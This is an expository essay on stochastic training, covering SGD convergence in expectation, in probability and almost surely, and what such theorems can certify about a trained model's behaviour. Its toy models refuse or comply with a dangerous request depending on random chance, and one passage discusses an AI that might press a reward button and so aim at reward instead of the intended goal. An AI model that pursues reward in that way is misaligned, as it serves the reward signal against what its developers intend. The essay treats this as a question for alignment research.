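# What convergence theorems for stochastic training can certify about a model's final behaviour

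## Training as a random process and what it means to certify a result

A convergence theorem is a mathematical result about where a repeated procedure ends up if it runs for long enough. In machine learning the procedure is training, in which a computer starts with a model that performs badly and adjusts it in many small, partly random steps until it scores well on some measure. Mathematicians have proved such theorems for many training methods. Each theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, the process settles down to a specified kind of outcome.

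Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, would like to know what kind of model a training run will produce before they have to rely on it. *Learning Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes training as a process that runs simple update rules for millions of steps while developers control only a few settings. Without a predictive theory, developers proceed by trial and error, "hoping the attractor we hit is the one we want". An attractor is a state towards which a system settles.

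### The update and its randomness

A model such as a neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Write x for the whole list of parameters, which in a large language model runs to billions of entries. For a single training example z, a loss function ℓ(x, z) returns a number that is large when the model with parameters x does badly on z. If the task is to predict a quantity, a common choice is the squared distance between the prediction and the true value. Training aims to make the average loss small:

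F(x) = E[ℓ(x, Z)],

where Z is an example drawn at random from the training distribution, and E denotes the average over such draws. F is the training objective.

If each training example is a fresh draw from the process that generates the data, F is the expected risk. If the algorithm instead keeps drawing from a fixed data set of N examples, F is the empirical risk, which is the average loss over those examples. Developers usually minimise the empirical risk because, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains, minimising the expected risk would require complete information about the distribution behind the data. A theorem about the empirical risk describes the model's performance on the data set.

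The gradient ∇F(x) is the direction in which F rises fastest, so a small move against it lowers the loss. Computing it exactly would need a pass through all the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate from one example or a small batch:

x(n+1) = x(n) − γ(n) · g(n).

Here the iterate x(n) is the model's parameters after n updates, γ(n) is the step size, or learning rate, and g(n) is the noisy gradient. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, splits g(n) into the true gradient plus an error that averages zero regardless of what happened earlier in the run. A single update can therefore raise the loss, but the average update lowers it if the steps are small enough.

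Reinforcement learning keeps this machinery and changes the objective. The model is now a policy, a rule that picks an action given the current situation, usually by giving each action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense: its situation is the text so far and its action is the next piece of text. After each action the environment returns a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, defines the value of a policy π from a starting state s(0) as the expected total reward,

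V(s(0)) = E[R(s(0), a(0)) + R(s(1), a(1)) + … + R(s(T), a(T))],

and the optimal policy as the one with the highest value, averaged over starting states. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters along a noisy estimate of the gradient of expected reward, uphill this time. There is a complication that ordinary SGD lacks. The policy's own actions help to determine which situations it meets, so the data shift as the policy improves.

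A training run is one execution of such an algorithm, and chance enters it at several points. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the random initial values of the parameters, the shuffling of the data, and random alterations to the training examples. It also reports that some graphics-processor operations return slightly different results each time they run, even when every random seed is fixed. In one test the difference was 0.003%. In reinforcement learning, sampled actions and the environment's responses add further randomness.

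Any one of these sources alone produces nearly as much variation between runs as all of them together. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the standard deviation in test accuracy after 64 passes through the data was 0.160 percentage points when initialisation, data order and data alterations all varied, and 0.158 when only initialisation varied. Runs can still differ after all randomness is removed from the algorithm. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that such runs were identical on ordinary processors, but that on graphics processors their parameters drifted apart within 100 steps.

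A spread of a sixth of a percentage point in accuracy is small, and other properties can vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Llama language model repeatedly on one data set with identical settings. Depending on the seed, the model could score 0.73 or 0.82 on a test of harmful responses. That was the most extreme case in the experiment. Harmfulness rose well above the original model's level in every case, so the seed affected the size of the increase but not its direction.

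### The parts of a convergence theorem

A convergence theorem has four parts: its assumptions, the quantity that converges, the sense in which it converges, and the limit. A standard result for SGD in Weissmann's notes shows all four.

The theorem assumes that the loss F has a lower bound and is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. It also assumes that the gradient noise averages zero and has a variance that grows no faster than the loss, and that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with γ(n) = 1/n. Under these assumptions, the loss F(x(n)) converges almost surely, which means with probability 1 over the randomness of the run (other theorems establish convergence in expectation or in probability). The parameters may keep moving. The limit of the loss is a finite random variable, so it may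 differ between runs, and it need not be the lowest value possible. The gradient also comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

Different assumptions give different limits. If F is also strongly convex, roughly a single bowl with at least some minimum curvature everywhere, Weissmann shows that the parameters converge almost surely to the one global minimum. Neural network losses do not have that shape. For more general losses, Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, prove that the iterates converge with probability 1 to a "(possibly random) connected component" of the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. They describe this as a convergence certificate for any run of the algorithm, in contrast to guarantees that hold on average, but state that the theorem does not characterise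 which component the run will reach.

### The certification test

An admissible limit is any end result that a theorem's conclusion allows. The theorem certifies a property of the trained model if the theorem's assumptions hold and every admissible limit has the property. If even one admissible limit lacks the property, the theorem does not certify it, but the trained model may still have it, since actual runs may never end at that limit.

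A model with one parameter is enough to see the test at work. Let the loss be

F(x) = (x² − 1)² / (1 + x²).

This curve has two minima, at x = +1 and x = −1, where the loss is 0, and a hump between them at x = 0, where the loss is 1. It is smooth enough for the theorem in Weissmann's notes to apply. Suppose that, given a certain dangerous request outside the training distribution, the model at +1 refuses and the model at −1 complies.

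With step size 0.1 and no noise, a run that starts at x = 0.5 moves to 0.656 and then to 0.781, while the loss falls from 0.45 to 0.227 to 0.094. Under the same settings, a run from −0.5 moves to −0.656 and then to −0.781, with the same loss at each step, so the loss curve can't be used to tell which of the two models training produced. If a run starts at exactly 0, where the slope is zero, only noise can move it, and if the noise is symmetric about zero, the run is equally likely to end at either minimum.

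"Training converges to a minimum" therefore certifies that the final loss is 0, that x² = 1, and anything else that is true of both minima. It doesn't certify the sign of x, so it can't tell us how the model will respond to the dangerous request. The theorem in Weissmann's notes certifies even less, because the gradient is also zero at the top of the hump, so the theorem allows a final loss of 1.

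Extra assumptions can restore a certificate. Suppose that every run starts at 0.5, that the step sizes shrink from 0.1 at the rate the theorem requires, and that the noise in the gradient never exceeds 1 in size. Between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 the slope is steeper than 1, so the noise cannot push a run backwards through that stretch, and no single step is long enough to jump over it from the right. The only stationary point a run can still reach is +1, so a theorem with these assumptions certifies refusal. The algorithm and the loss are the same as before, but the assumptions reduce the set of admissible limits. Someone then has to check these three additional assumptions against the real run.

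### Four inferences from a theorem to a claim about values

Arguing from a convergence theorem to a claim about what a trained model values takes four inferences, any of which can fail even if the others hold. We have to infer that the actual training run satisfies the theorem's assumptions, that the run gets close to the limit, that the model behaves a certain way at that limit, and that this behaviour reflects a particular objective.

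Experiments can partly settle whether real training meets the theorems' assumptions. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier (ResNet101) and a language model (Transformer-XL) and tracked both the loss and the size of the gradient. The loss levelled off but the gradient did not go to zero, even when they extended one image run from 90 passes through the data to 300. On a smaller image task, the gradient did go to zero. The paper uses a toy example to illustrate one possible cause, a step size that is too large. For the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, gradient descent provably reaches a stationary point if the step size is below 0.02. At 0.01 it does so quickly, but at 0.04 it cycles among a few points indefinitely. The large runs used step sizes that were constant, fell in stages or, in one language-model run,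 fell along a cosine curve over a fixed number of updates. None of these schedules shrinks the steps indefinitely at the rate that the almost-sure theorems require, so those theorems did not apply to the runs, and the runs do not refute them.

The failure of a theorem's assumptions does not show that training has gone badly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that classical theory gave clean guarantees for simple learning systems, and that neural networks optimise and generalise better than those guarantees can explain. Practitioners still find most of their training methods by trial and error.

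There is also a gap between a run and its limit, because the limit is defined over infinitely many updates and every actual run stops. Weissmann sets the stopping rule aside and studies the algorithm's long-run behaviour. The basic almost-sure theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the loss could still be far from its limit after any given number of updates. Some safety proposals have the same problem. AISI notes that a proof about a game-theoretic equilibrium protects anyone only if training has converged far enough.

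Even if the limit is known exactly, it is a list of numbers, while a claim about behaviour concerns what the model does with particular inputs. Low average loss constrains behaviour on the training distribution only on average. A model with an error rate of 0.1% could fail on every input of some type that makes up 0.1% of the distribution. Low loss does not constrain behaviour outside the distribution because, as AISI notes, infinitely many functions can match the training data and diverge elsewhere. Weissmann treats performance on unseen data as a separate question from training and leaves it out of the notes.

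Language models trained in the same way on ordinary text can still behave differently if their random seeds differ. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between such models. (They use "convergence" to mean agreement between runs, not one run approaching a limit.) After an initial uniform phase, the models' predictions quickly became more similar and then quickly diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, with size speeding this up, but the smaller ones never did. Scale may therefore narrow the range of outcomes in practice, at least for common words, where agreement was most reliable. This is only an observation about the runs they measured, and a certificate would need a theorem that rules out the other outcomes.

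The remaining inference is from behaviour to a learned objective, a goal that the trained model itself has. This step is easy to overlook because *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's goal as maximising expected reward. That definition describes the problem the designer has set, and whether the trained policy contains anything like a desire for reward is a further question. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in general it need not. In its example, training has reinforced an AI's thoughts about trash, and the AI then considers pressing a button that delivers reward. Because training has never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reward as such, the essay argues that there is no reason for the AI to press it. The essay also discusses convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy for a reward function.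 Even if such a theorem holds for a training environment without the button, a policy that aims at clean floors and a policy that aims at reward can choose the same action in every situation that training contains and earn the same expected reward, so the theorem allows training to converge to either.

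## Convergence in expectation, in probability and almost surely

Definitions of convergence for random sequences differ in how much they guarantee about a single training run. The differences are easier to see in a table with one row for each possible run and one column for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after a given number of updates. The entry in column n is the excess loss X(n), which is that run's loss after n updates minus the lowest possible loss. Convergence in expectation and convergence in probability concern one column at a time, while almost-sure convergence concerns whole rows.

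### Four definitions

Let X be the limit, which for excess loss is usually 0. The sequence X(n) converges to X in expectation, or in mean, if

E|X(n) − X| → 0.

For excess loss with limit 0, this means the average of column n tends to 0. Liu and Yuan (2022) note in *On Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Methods* that the vast majority of published convergence rates for these methods are in expectation.

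The sequence converges in probability if, for every ε > 0,

P(|X(n) − X| > ε) → 0.

Here the share of runs that are off by more than ε at checkpoint n shrinks to zero.

It converges almost surely if P(X(n) → X) = 1, so that all rows settle down except for a set of probability zero. An equivalent condition is that, for every ε > 0,

P(|X(m) − X| > ε for some m ≥ n) → 0.

The words "for some m ≥ n" distinguish almost-sure convergence from convergence in probability. Almost-sure convergence limits the share of runs that are off at checkpoint n or any later checkpoint.

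Convergence in distribution is weaker than all of these. It requires only that P(X(n) ≤ t) → P(X ≤ t) at every t where P(X ≤ t) is continuous. A histogram of column n then approaches a fixed shape, but the values in individual runs can keep changing.

### Which kinds imply which

Almost-sure convergence implies convergence in probability, because a run that is off at checkpoint n is off at some checkpoint from n onwards. Convergence in expectation also implies convergence in probability, by an inequality explained below. Convergence in probability implies convergence in distribution. None of these implications holds in reverse without extra conditions, and neither convergence in expectation nor almost-sure convergence implies the other.

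Suppose that the X(n) are independent and that X(n) equals 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 at checkpoint n tends to 0, so the sequence converges to 0 in probability. Its mean is 1/n, so it converges in expectation too. But the chance of seeing no 1 between checkpoints 1,001 and M is

(1 − 1/1001)(1 − 1/1002) … (1 − 1/M) = 1000/M.

That is one half for M = 2,000 and one in a thousand for M = 1,000,000. It tends to 0 as M grows, so another 1 is certain to come, as it is after any later checkpoint. This is a case of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas. If the probabilities of a list of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of them happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many happen. Here the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

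Convergence in probability covers one late checkpoint fixed in advance, not all the later ones together. A developer who commits to checkpoint 1,000 gets a bad model with probability 0.1%, but if training continues forever, almost every run keeps producing bad checkpoints. If the developer saves only checkpoints 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the failure probabilities are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, which have a finite sum, so almost every run saves only finitely many bad models. Similarly, any sequence that converges in probability has a subsequence that converges almost surely.

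Now let X(n) equal n² with probability 1/n² and 0 otherwise. The probabilities have a finite sum, so almost every run eventually stays at 0, and X(n) converges to 0 almost surely. But its mean is n² × 1/n² = 1 at every checkpoint, so it does not converge to 0 in expectation. At checkpoint 1,000, that mean comes entirely from the one run in a million that has a loss of a million, and a developer who averaged twenty runs would almost certainly record 0. The example requires losses that grow without limit. If X(n) never exceeds some bound B, then E[X(n)] is at most ε + B · P(X(n) > ε), so convergence in probability implies convergence in expectation. This applies to error rates, which lie between 0 and 1.

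Training runs can converge in distribution even if no single run ever settles. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, which refuses a dangerous request at x = +1 and complies at x = −1, suppose a coin toss places each run at one of these two minima and every update moves it to the other. At every checkpoint half of the runs refuse and half comply, so the distribution has converged while each run keeps alternating. SGD on that loss would not behave this way, but the definition allows it. The problem disappears if the limit is a constant, because nearly all runs must then be close to that value at any late enough checkpoint.

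### From an average over runs to a single run

A developer who trains one large model gets one row of the table. Markov's inequality turns an average over all rows into a probability for one. If X is never negative and a > 0, then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

If X is the excess loss, which is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a for any a > 0, because runs with X ≥ a contribute at least a · P(X ≥ a) to the average. If the expected excess loss is 0.01, at most 10% of runs have an excess loss of 0.1 or more, and at most 1% have an excess loss of 1 or more. The inequality cannot be improved without more information. An expected excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with every run ending at 0.01, and also with 1 run in 100 ending at 1 and the rest at 0.

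A high-probability bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after T updates is at most b(T, δ)". The number δ is the failure probability, and a bound's usefulness depends heavily on how fast b grows as δ shrinks. Markov's inequality gives a bound that grows like 1/δ, which is expensive. In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) prove that N updates of SGD on a smooth loss, which need not be convex, give an expected squared gradient of at most

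L · (L·D²/N + 2Dσ/√N).

Here L is the smoothness constant, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise, and D² is twice the initial excess loss divided by L. The bound applies to an iterate picked at random from the run. If L = σ = 1 and the initial excess loss is 2, then D = 2, and after a million updates the bound on the expected squared gradient norm is about 0.004. By Markov's inequality, the squared gradient norm is then 0.4 or more in at most 1% of runs. Reducing that 1% to one in a million by the same argument requires a bound 10,000 times smaller, which takes 100 million times as many updates.

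Several independent runs can give the same confidence with much less computation. Each run has at most an even chance of exceeding twice the bound that holds in expectation, so the chance that 20 runs all exceed it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. To find a good run among the candidates, Ghadimi and Lan estimate each one's gradient from fresh samples. If the noise is only known to have finite variance, the number of samples this takes still grows like 1/δ. With light-tailed noise, where very large errors are exponentially rare, it grows roughly like the logarithm of 1/δ. Selecting by loss can also take many samples. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* that estimating a candidate's loss to within 1/T takes about T² samples, whereas the run that produced it used about T.

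They also prove bounds for a single run. For a convex loss (one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points) with bounded slope and bounded gradient noise, the error of the final iterate is at most a constant times

log(T) · log(1/δ) / √T

with probability at least 1 − δ. Moving from δ = 1% to one in a million triples log(1/δ), so it takes roughly ten times as many updates, where Markov's inequality would demand about 100 million times as many.

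This logarithmic dependence relies on light-tailed noise. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (Ou, Paudice and Wang, 2026) cites a result that, if the noise is only assumed to have bounded variance, the number of updates that SGD with a constant step size needs can grow like a power of 1/δ, even on a smooth, strongly convex loss. *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) recovers logarithmic dependence, even if the noise has infinite variance, by clipping, which means shrinking any gradient estimate that exceeds a set size. However, *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) states that the step sizes and clipping levels prescribed for its own clipped methods depend on the length of the run, the desired confidence, and properties of the noise and the loss, all of which a developer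 would have to know before training starts.

### Stopping a run and knowing when it has settled

Most high-probability bounds apply at a number of updates fixed in advance. They do not cover the common practice of deciding when to stop based on the run itself, for instance when the measured loss has stopped falling. In the independent sequence with failure probability 1/n, any planned checkpoint after the thousandth has a less than 0.1% chance of failure, but the rule "stop at the first failure after checkpoint 1,000" delivers a failed model every time. No developer would adopt that rule, but any rule that depends on what happens during the run can favour some kinds of checkpoint over others.

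A time-uniform bound avoids the problem because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at every checkpoint at once. As *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) explains, it therefore remains valid whenever a data-dependent rule ends the run. One way to get such a bound is to divide the failure probability among the checkpoints, giving checkpoint n the amount 6δ/(π²n²), so that the amounts add up to δ. If the original bound depends on log(1/δ), the increase is modest. With δ = 1%, the logarithm at the millionth checkpoint is about seven times larger than before. If the bound depends on 1/δ, this method multiplies it by something like n², so a bound that was falling like 1/√n now grows.

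Such time-uniform bounds are still worst-case. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) observes that they depend on the number of updates and general properties of the problem, and do not adapt to the particular run. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) constructs performance certificates for convex problems that remain valid under any data-dependent stopping rule.

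Almost-sure convergence covers the whole tail of a run, which a fixed-time bound does not. It implies that for any ε and δ there is some n after which a share 1 − δ of runs stay within ε of their limits forever, but a bare almost-sure theorem provides no way to calculate that n. Many of these theorems, including the basic one for SGD in Weissmann's notes, rest on a 1971 result by Robbins and Siegmund about random sequences that fall on average, apart from errors with a finite sum. Neri and Powell (2024) explain in *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* that no general rate can exist for this result, because the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

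Neri and Powell instead bound how long it takes to reach a stretch in which the sequence barely changes. In one case they use, the sequence is never negative and its expected next value never exceeds its current value. If its initial mean is below 2 and training is divided into non-overlapping windows of any lengths fixed in advance, their constants imply that roughly the first 8 million windows include at least one in which the sequence has over a 90% chance of varying by less than 0.1. The bound does not identify the window, and the sequence may move again afterwards. A flat loss curve over one stretch of training is therefore weak evidence that the run has reached its limit.

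With stronger assumptions, almost-sure theorems can include a rate, but the constant in it usually differs from run to run. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, proves a bound of the form

excess loss after t updates ≤ Z · ρ^t, with ρ < 1,

for losses and noise that resemble those of very large networks in some respects. The number Z is random. With ρ = 0.99, a run with Z = 1 has an excess loss below 0.01 after 459 updates, while the bound for a run with Z = 10¹⁰⁰ takes more than 23,000 updates to get there. Wojtowytsch warns that Z is typically too large for the bound to mean much in practice.

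Requiring good behaviour along every path can also slow the best possible rate. For smooth convex losses, the expected error of the final iterate can fall at a rate of about n^(−1/2) if the noise has bounded variance. Ou and colleagues show that the best almost-sure rate in the worst case is only about n^(−1/3) if the gradient vanishes at some minimum, and n^(−1/4) if constraints on the parameters prevent that. At these three rates, cutting the error tenfold takes about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times as many updates.

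Their proof shows how recurring failures, like those in the 1/n example, can arise in SGD. They construct a loss with two parameters. One has to cross flatter and flatter regions, which requires large steps. The other is hit by rare shocks, which large steps make more damaging. With a step-size rule that cannot react to the current gradient estimate, SGD either makes too little progress or suffers damaging shocks infinitely often. These shocks barely affect the average over runs because few runs suffer one at any given time.

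### Last, best, averaged and random iterates

Each kind of convergence above applies to a sequence of outputs, and a theorem's output need not be the model at the end of training. The last iterate is x(T), the parameters after the final update. The best iterate is whichever of x(1), …, x(T) has the best value of the theorem's measure, such as the smallest gradient. An averaged iterate is a weighted mean of the parameters from different steps, and a random iterate is one chosen at random from the run.

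Guarantees for the last checkpoint, the best checkpoint and one drawn at random can differ greatly. Suppose a run has excess loss 1 at checkpoints 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 at all the others. Only seven of the first million checkpoints have excess loss 1, so the average is 0.000007 and a checkpoint drawn at random almost certainly has excess loss 0, but the last of the million has excess loss 1. If the excess loss instead alternates between 0 and 1, the best checkpoint has excess loss 0, while a random one has excess loss 1 half the time.

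*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same separation occurs with a standard learning algorithm. Two players, each with two actions, adjust their strategies in a zero-sum game, and the error measures how far they are from equilibrium. For the class of games studied, the error of the best iterate after T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/6), so halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The average error over all rounds can't be guaranteed to fall faster than about 1/log T, and halving this bound requires squaring the number of rounds. The last iterate converges in each game, but no single rate holds for all the games.

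SGD can increase the loss, so theorists often settle for guarantees about a weaker output than the final iterate. Weissmann's basic rate for convex losses applies to a weighted average of the iterates, because noise prevents the loss from falling steadily during a run and the proof bounds only a weighted sum of the losses. By convexity, the loss at the average is no higher than the average of the losses. This step fails without convexity. In the one-parameter model, for example, iterates at +1 and −1 average to 0, the top of the hump between the two minima.

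Even on convex losses, the last iterate can be the worst of the run. For each T, Harvey and colleagues construct a convex loss on which noiseless gradient descent with step sizes 1/√t raises the loss at each of the first T updates. The last iterate's error is still at most about log T times the best achievable, and their example shows that this factor is sometimes unavoidable.

For non-convex losses, Weissmann proves that the smallest expected squared gradient over the first K updates is at most of order log(K)/√K. So at some update the squared gradient, averaged over runs, is small, but the theorem does not identify which update. A developer cannot simply search for the best iterate either because, as Ghadimi and Lan point out, the true gradient is never known exactly, and estimating it at every iterate takes extra computation and adds error. They instead have the algorithm choose its stopping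 time at random, which makes the expected squared gradient at the output equal to a weighted average of the expected squared gradients over the run.

Developers do not normally choose which iterate to deploy at random. According to Ou and colleagues, the last iterate is the one "monitored, deployed, and used to decide when to stop". Wojtowytsch adds that storing a list of earlier iterates, or maintaining a non-trivial weighted average of them, takes a lot of computing resources for models with millions of parameters. Some developers keep the checkpoint with the best score on held-out data, but the "best iterate" in the theorems is usually the one with the smallest gradient or training loss. A guarantee for a random or averaged iterate applies to the deployed model only if the developer deploys that iterate or a further argument connects the two. The theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues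 in the previous section is about the last iterate, so it applies directly when that iterate is deployed.

### What the probability ranges over

The probabilities in these theorems range over training runs, not over the inputs that a deployed model receives. If a bound holds with failure probability δ = 1%, each run has at most a 1% chance of producing a model that violates it. This doesn't imply that a particular model fails on at most 1% of requests, and rare deployment inputs need a separate argument. A developer usually trains a big model once and serves copies of it to everyone, so if that run produces a model that violates the bound, every user gets that model.

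Different runs can end in different places even when convergence has probability 1, because the limit X may be random, with one value for each row of the table. Even for convex losses, *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball* (2020) proves only that the iterates converge almost surely to some minimiser. If there are several minimisers, the one a run reaches can depend on chance.

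A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how this happens. Let the loss on one training example be x²/2 + zy, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The terms in z cancel on average, so the training objective is x²/2 and y has no effect on it. Each example nevertheless pushes y up or down. With step size 1/n and a start at y = 0, the final value of y is

±1 ± 1/2 ± 1/3 ± 1/4 ± …

with independent random signs. This series converges almost surely, and x converges to 0, so every run reaches the minimum of the training objective except on a set of probability zero. Its sum has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.28.

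After 10,000 updates, the remaining movement in y has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so successive checkpoints of one run look almost identical. But the difference between the final values of y in two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the model refuses a dangerous request when y is positive and complies when y is negative, half of all runs produce a model that complies.

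## Stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps

In the two-parameter example above, each run settled because its step sizes, 1/n, shrank at a suitable rate. Most almost-sure theorems for SGD rely on two conditions on the step sizes that go back to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro:

γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + … = ∞ and γ(1)² + γ(2)² + γ(3)² + … < ∞.

Step sizes of n^(−p) satisfy both if p is greater than 1/2 and at most 1.

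### What each condition prevents

The first condition keeps the step sizes from stopping a run before it can reach a stationary point. If the step sizes add up to a finite number S and the gradient estimates never exceed G in size, the parameters can't move more than G · S from where they started, even if the nearest stationary point is farther away.

Gradient descent without noise on f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient at x is x, multiplies x by 1 − γ(n) at each update, where γ(n) is the step size. Starting from x = 1 with step sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, x goes to 0.5, 0.375, 0.328 and 0.308, and converges to about 0.289. The gradient there is also about 0.289, and the only stationary point is at 0. With step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, x goes to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and converges to 0.

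A developer who judged these runs by how much the parameters still move would choose the wrong one. The 20th update moves the first run by less than 0.0000003 and the second by about 0.0024. Dividing the movement by the step size gives the gradient, which is 0.289 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, so weights that have stopped moving are not evidence of a stationary point. In real training the result also includes noise, and the developer has to average over a lot of data to estimate the gradient.

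The second condition limits how much noise accumulates. In the two-parameter model, only noise moves y. With step sizes 1/n, the total variance of these moves is finite and y converges. With step sizes 1/√n, the variance after n updates is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, so y never converges. The loss still converges to its minimum because it depends only on x.

Where the loss rises in every direction from the solution, the gradient keeps correcting errors from earlier noise, and steps that shrink more slowly can be enough for convergence. If the steps don't shrink at all, SGD can remain in a neighbourhood of the solution without converging to it, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

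### Tracking the gradient flow

One way to prove almost-sure convergence is the ODE method, which compares SGD with an ordinary differential equation called the gradient flow:

dx/dt = −∇F(x).

Along the flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient, so it keeps falling except at a stationary point. To compare SGD with the flow, we assign update n the time t(n) = γ(1) + … + γ(n) and join successive iterates with straight lines. Each SGD update then follows the flow's direction for a time γ(n), with errors from the noise and from the change in the gradient during the step, both of which fade as the steps shrink.

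Suppose that γ(n) = 1/n and that the noise has variance 1. One unit of time starting at update 1,000 contains about 1,718 updates, and their noise adds up to a displacement with a standard deviation of about 0.025. One unit of time starting at update 1,000,000 contains about 1.7 million smaller updates, whose noise mostly cancels, so the standard deviation is only 0.0008.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a precise version of this property. If the flow starts at SGD's current iterate and both run for any fixed time T, the largest gap between them tends to 0 as the starting point moves later in the run. The comparison restarts from a new iterate each time, so SGD need not stay near any single path of the flow, and noise can still determine which minimum it reaches.

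The first Robbins–Monro condition ensures that the elapsed time t(n), the sum of the step sizes, grows without bound. With step sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, t(n) approaches only 1, and even the exact flow on x²/2, started at x = 1, would only have reached 0.368 by then.

Iterates that track the flow in this sense need not converge to the same place as the flow. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give an example in which a point moves right at speed 1 while its height h shrinks at the rate h/(1 + t), where t is its horizontal position. Every path sinks towards height 0, but more and more slowly as it moves right. A path that passes through height 1 at t = 999 is still at height 0.99 ten time units later. A curve that moves right at speed 1 and stays at height 1 therefore tracks the system more and more closely without ever sinking, because it runs off to infinity. Proofs by the ODE method need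 to exclude this, and much of the earlier literature did so by assuming that the iterates stay bounded.

### The almost-sure theorem

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove boundedness from the following assumptions:

- The loss F has as many derivatives as the model has parameters. Its gradient never exceeds some size G and changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- For every level c below the supremum of F, the parameters with loss at most c form a bounded set.
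- For some ε > 0, the parameters at which the gradient is no larger than ε form a bounded set.
- The gradient noise averages zero, and the q-th power of its size has a bounded average, for some q ≥ 2.
- The step sizes are proportional to n^(−p), where p is greater than 2/(q + 2) and at most 1.

If the noise has only a finite variance, then q = 2 and p must exceed 1/2, as Robbins and Monro require. If q = 4, any p above 1/3 is enough, and if the noise is bounded, any positive p up to 1 is enough.

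Under these assumptions, almost every run converges to a connected component of the set of stationary points, and F is constant on that component. The component might be a single point, a curve or a higher-dimensional surface. The run gets ever closer to the component but may keep drifting along it. So the theorem guarantees that the gradient at the last iterate tends to zero, whereas the basic theorem in Weissmann's notes guarantees only that the gradient gets close to zero again and again.

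The results so far don't rule out a run ending at a saddle or a local maximum. A strict saddle is a stationary point from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, such as the origin for the loss x²/2 − y²/2. Without noise, a run that starts with y = 0 converges to the origin. But each update multiplies y by 1 + γ(n), so even a tiny displacement from y = 0 keeps growing.

To show that SGD avoids strict saddles, Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded and "uniformly exciting", meaning that its average push in every direction is at least some fixed amount, wherever the parameters are. They also require the nonzero curvatures along a connected set of strict saddles to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Then SGD has probability 0 of converging to that set from any starting point. Earlier almost-sure results covered only saddles with no flat directions,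 which is too restrictive for neural networks.

This result applies to the one-parameter model if the loss is altered far from the origin so that its slope stays bounded. It rules out the top of the hump as a limit, leaving only +1 and −1. The theorems now certify that the final loss is 0, but still not whether the model refuses the dangerous request.

The exciting-noise condition is hard to meet in neural networks. The gradient noise on a fixed data set is a combination of the gradients on individual examples, so with N examples it spans at most N directions. A model with a million parameters and 60,000 training examples must therefore have directions with no gradient noise. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the condition typically holds when there are at least as many examples as parameters.

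Some saddles in networks are not strict. Suppose a model multiplies its input by three weights in turn, with loss (1 − w₁w₂w₃)²/2. At w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = 0 the curvature is zero in every direction, but the loss falls if all three weights increase together. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that noiseless gradient dynamics avoid certain kinds of non-strict saddle from almost every starting point, but this result does not cover SGD. The paper does not prove a broader conjecture that would have a wide range of applications to linear networks.

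The theorem gives no rate for the run as a whole, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove one near a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the run stays near that minimum, the expected squared distance between the last iterate and the minimum is at most of order n^(−p). This favours p = 1 at the end of training, although such small steps early on could make progress very slow. They therefore suggest a constant step size followed by a "cooldown" with steps of 1/n. When they trained an image classifier this way, the cooldown lowered the training loss from every checkpoint they tried.

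### Theorems that allow parameters to diverge

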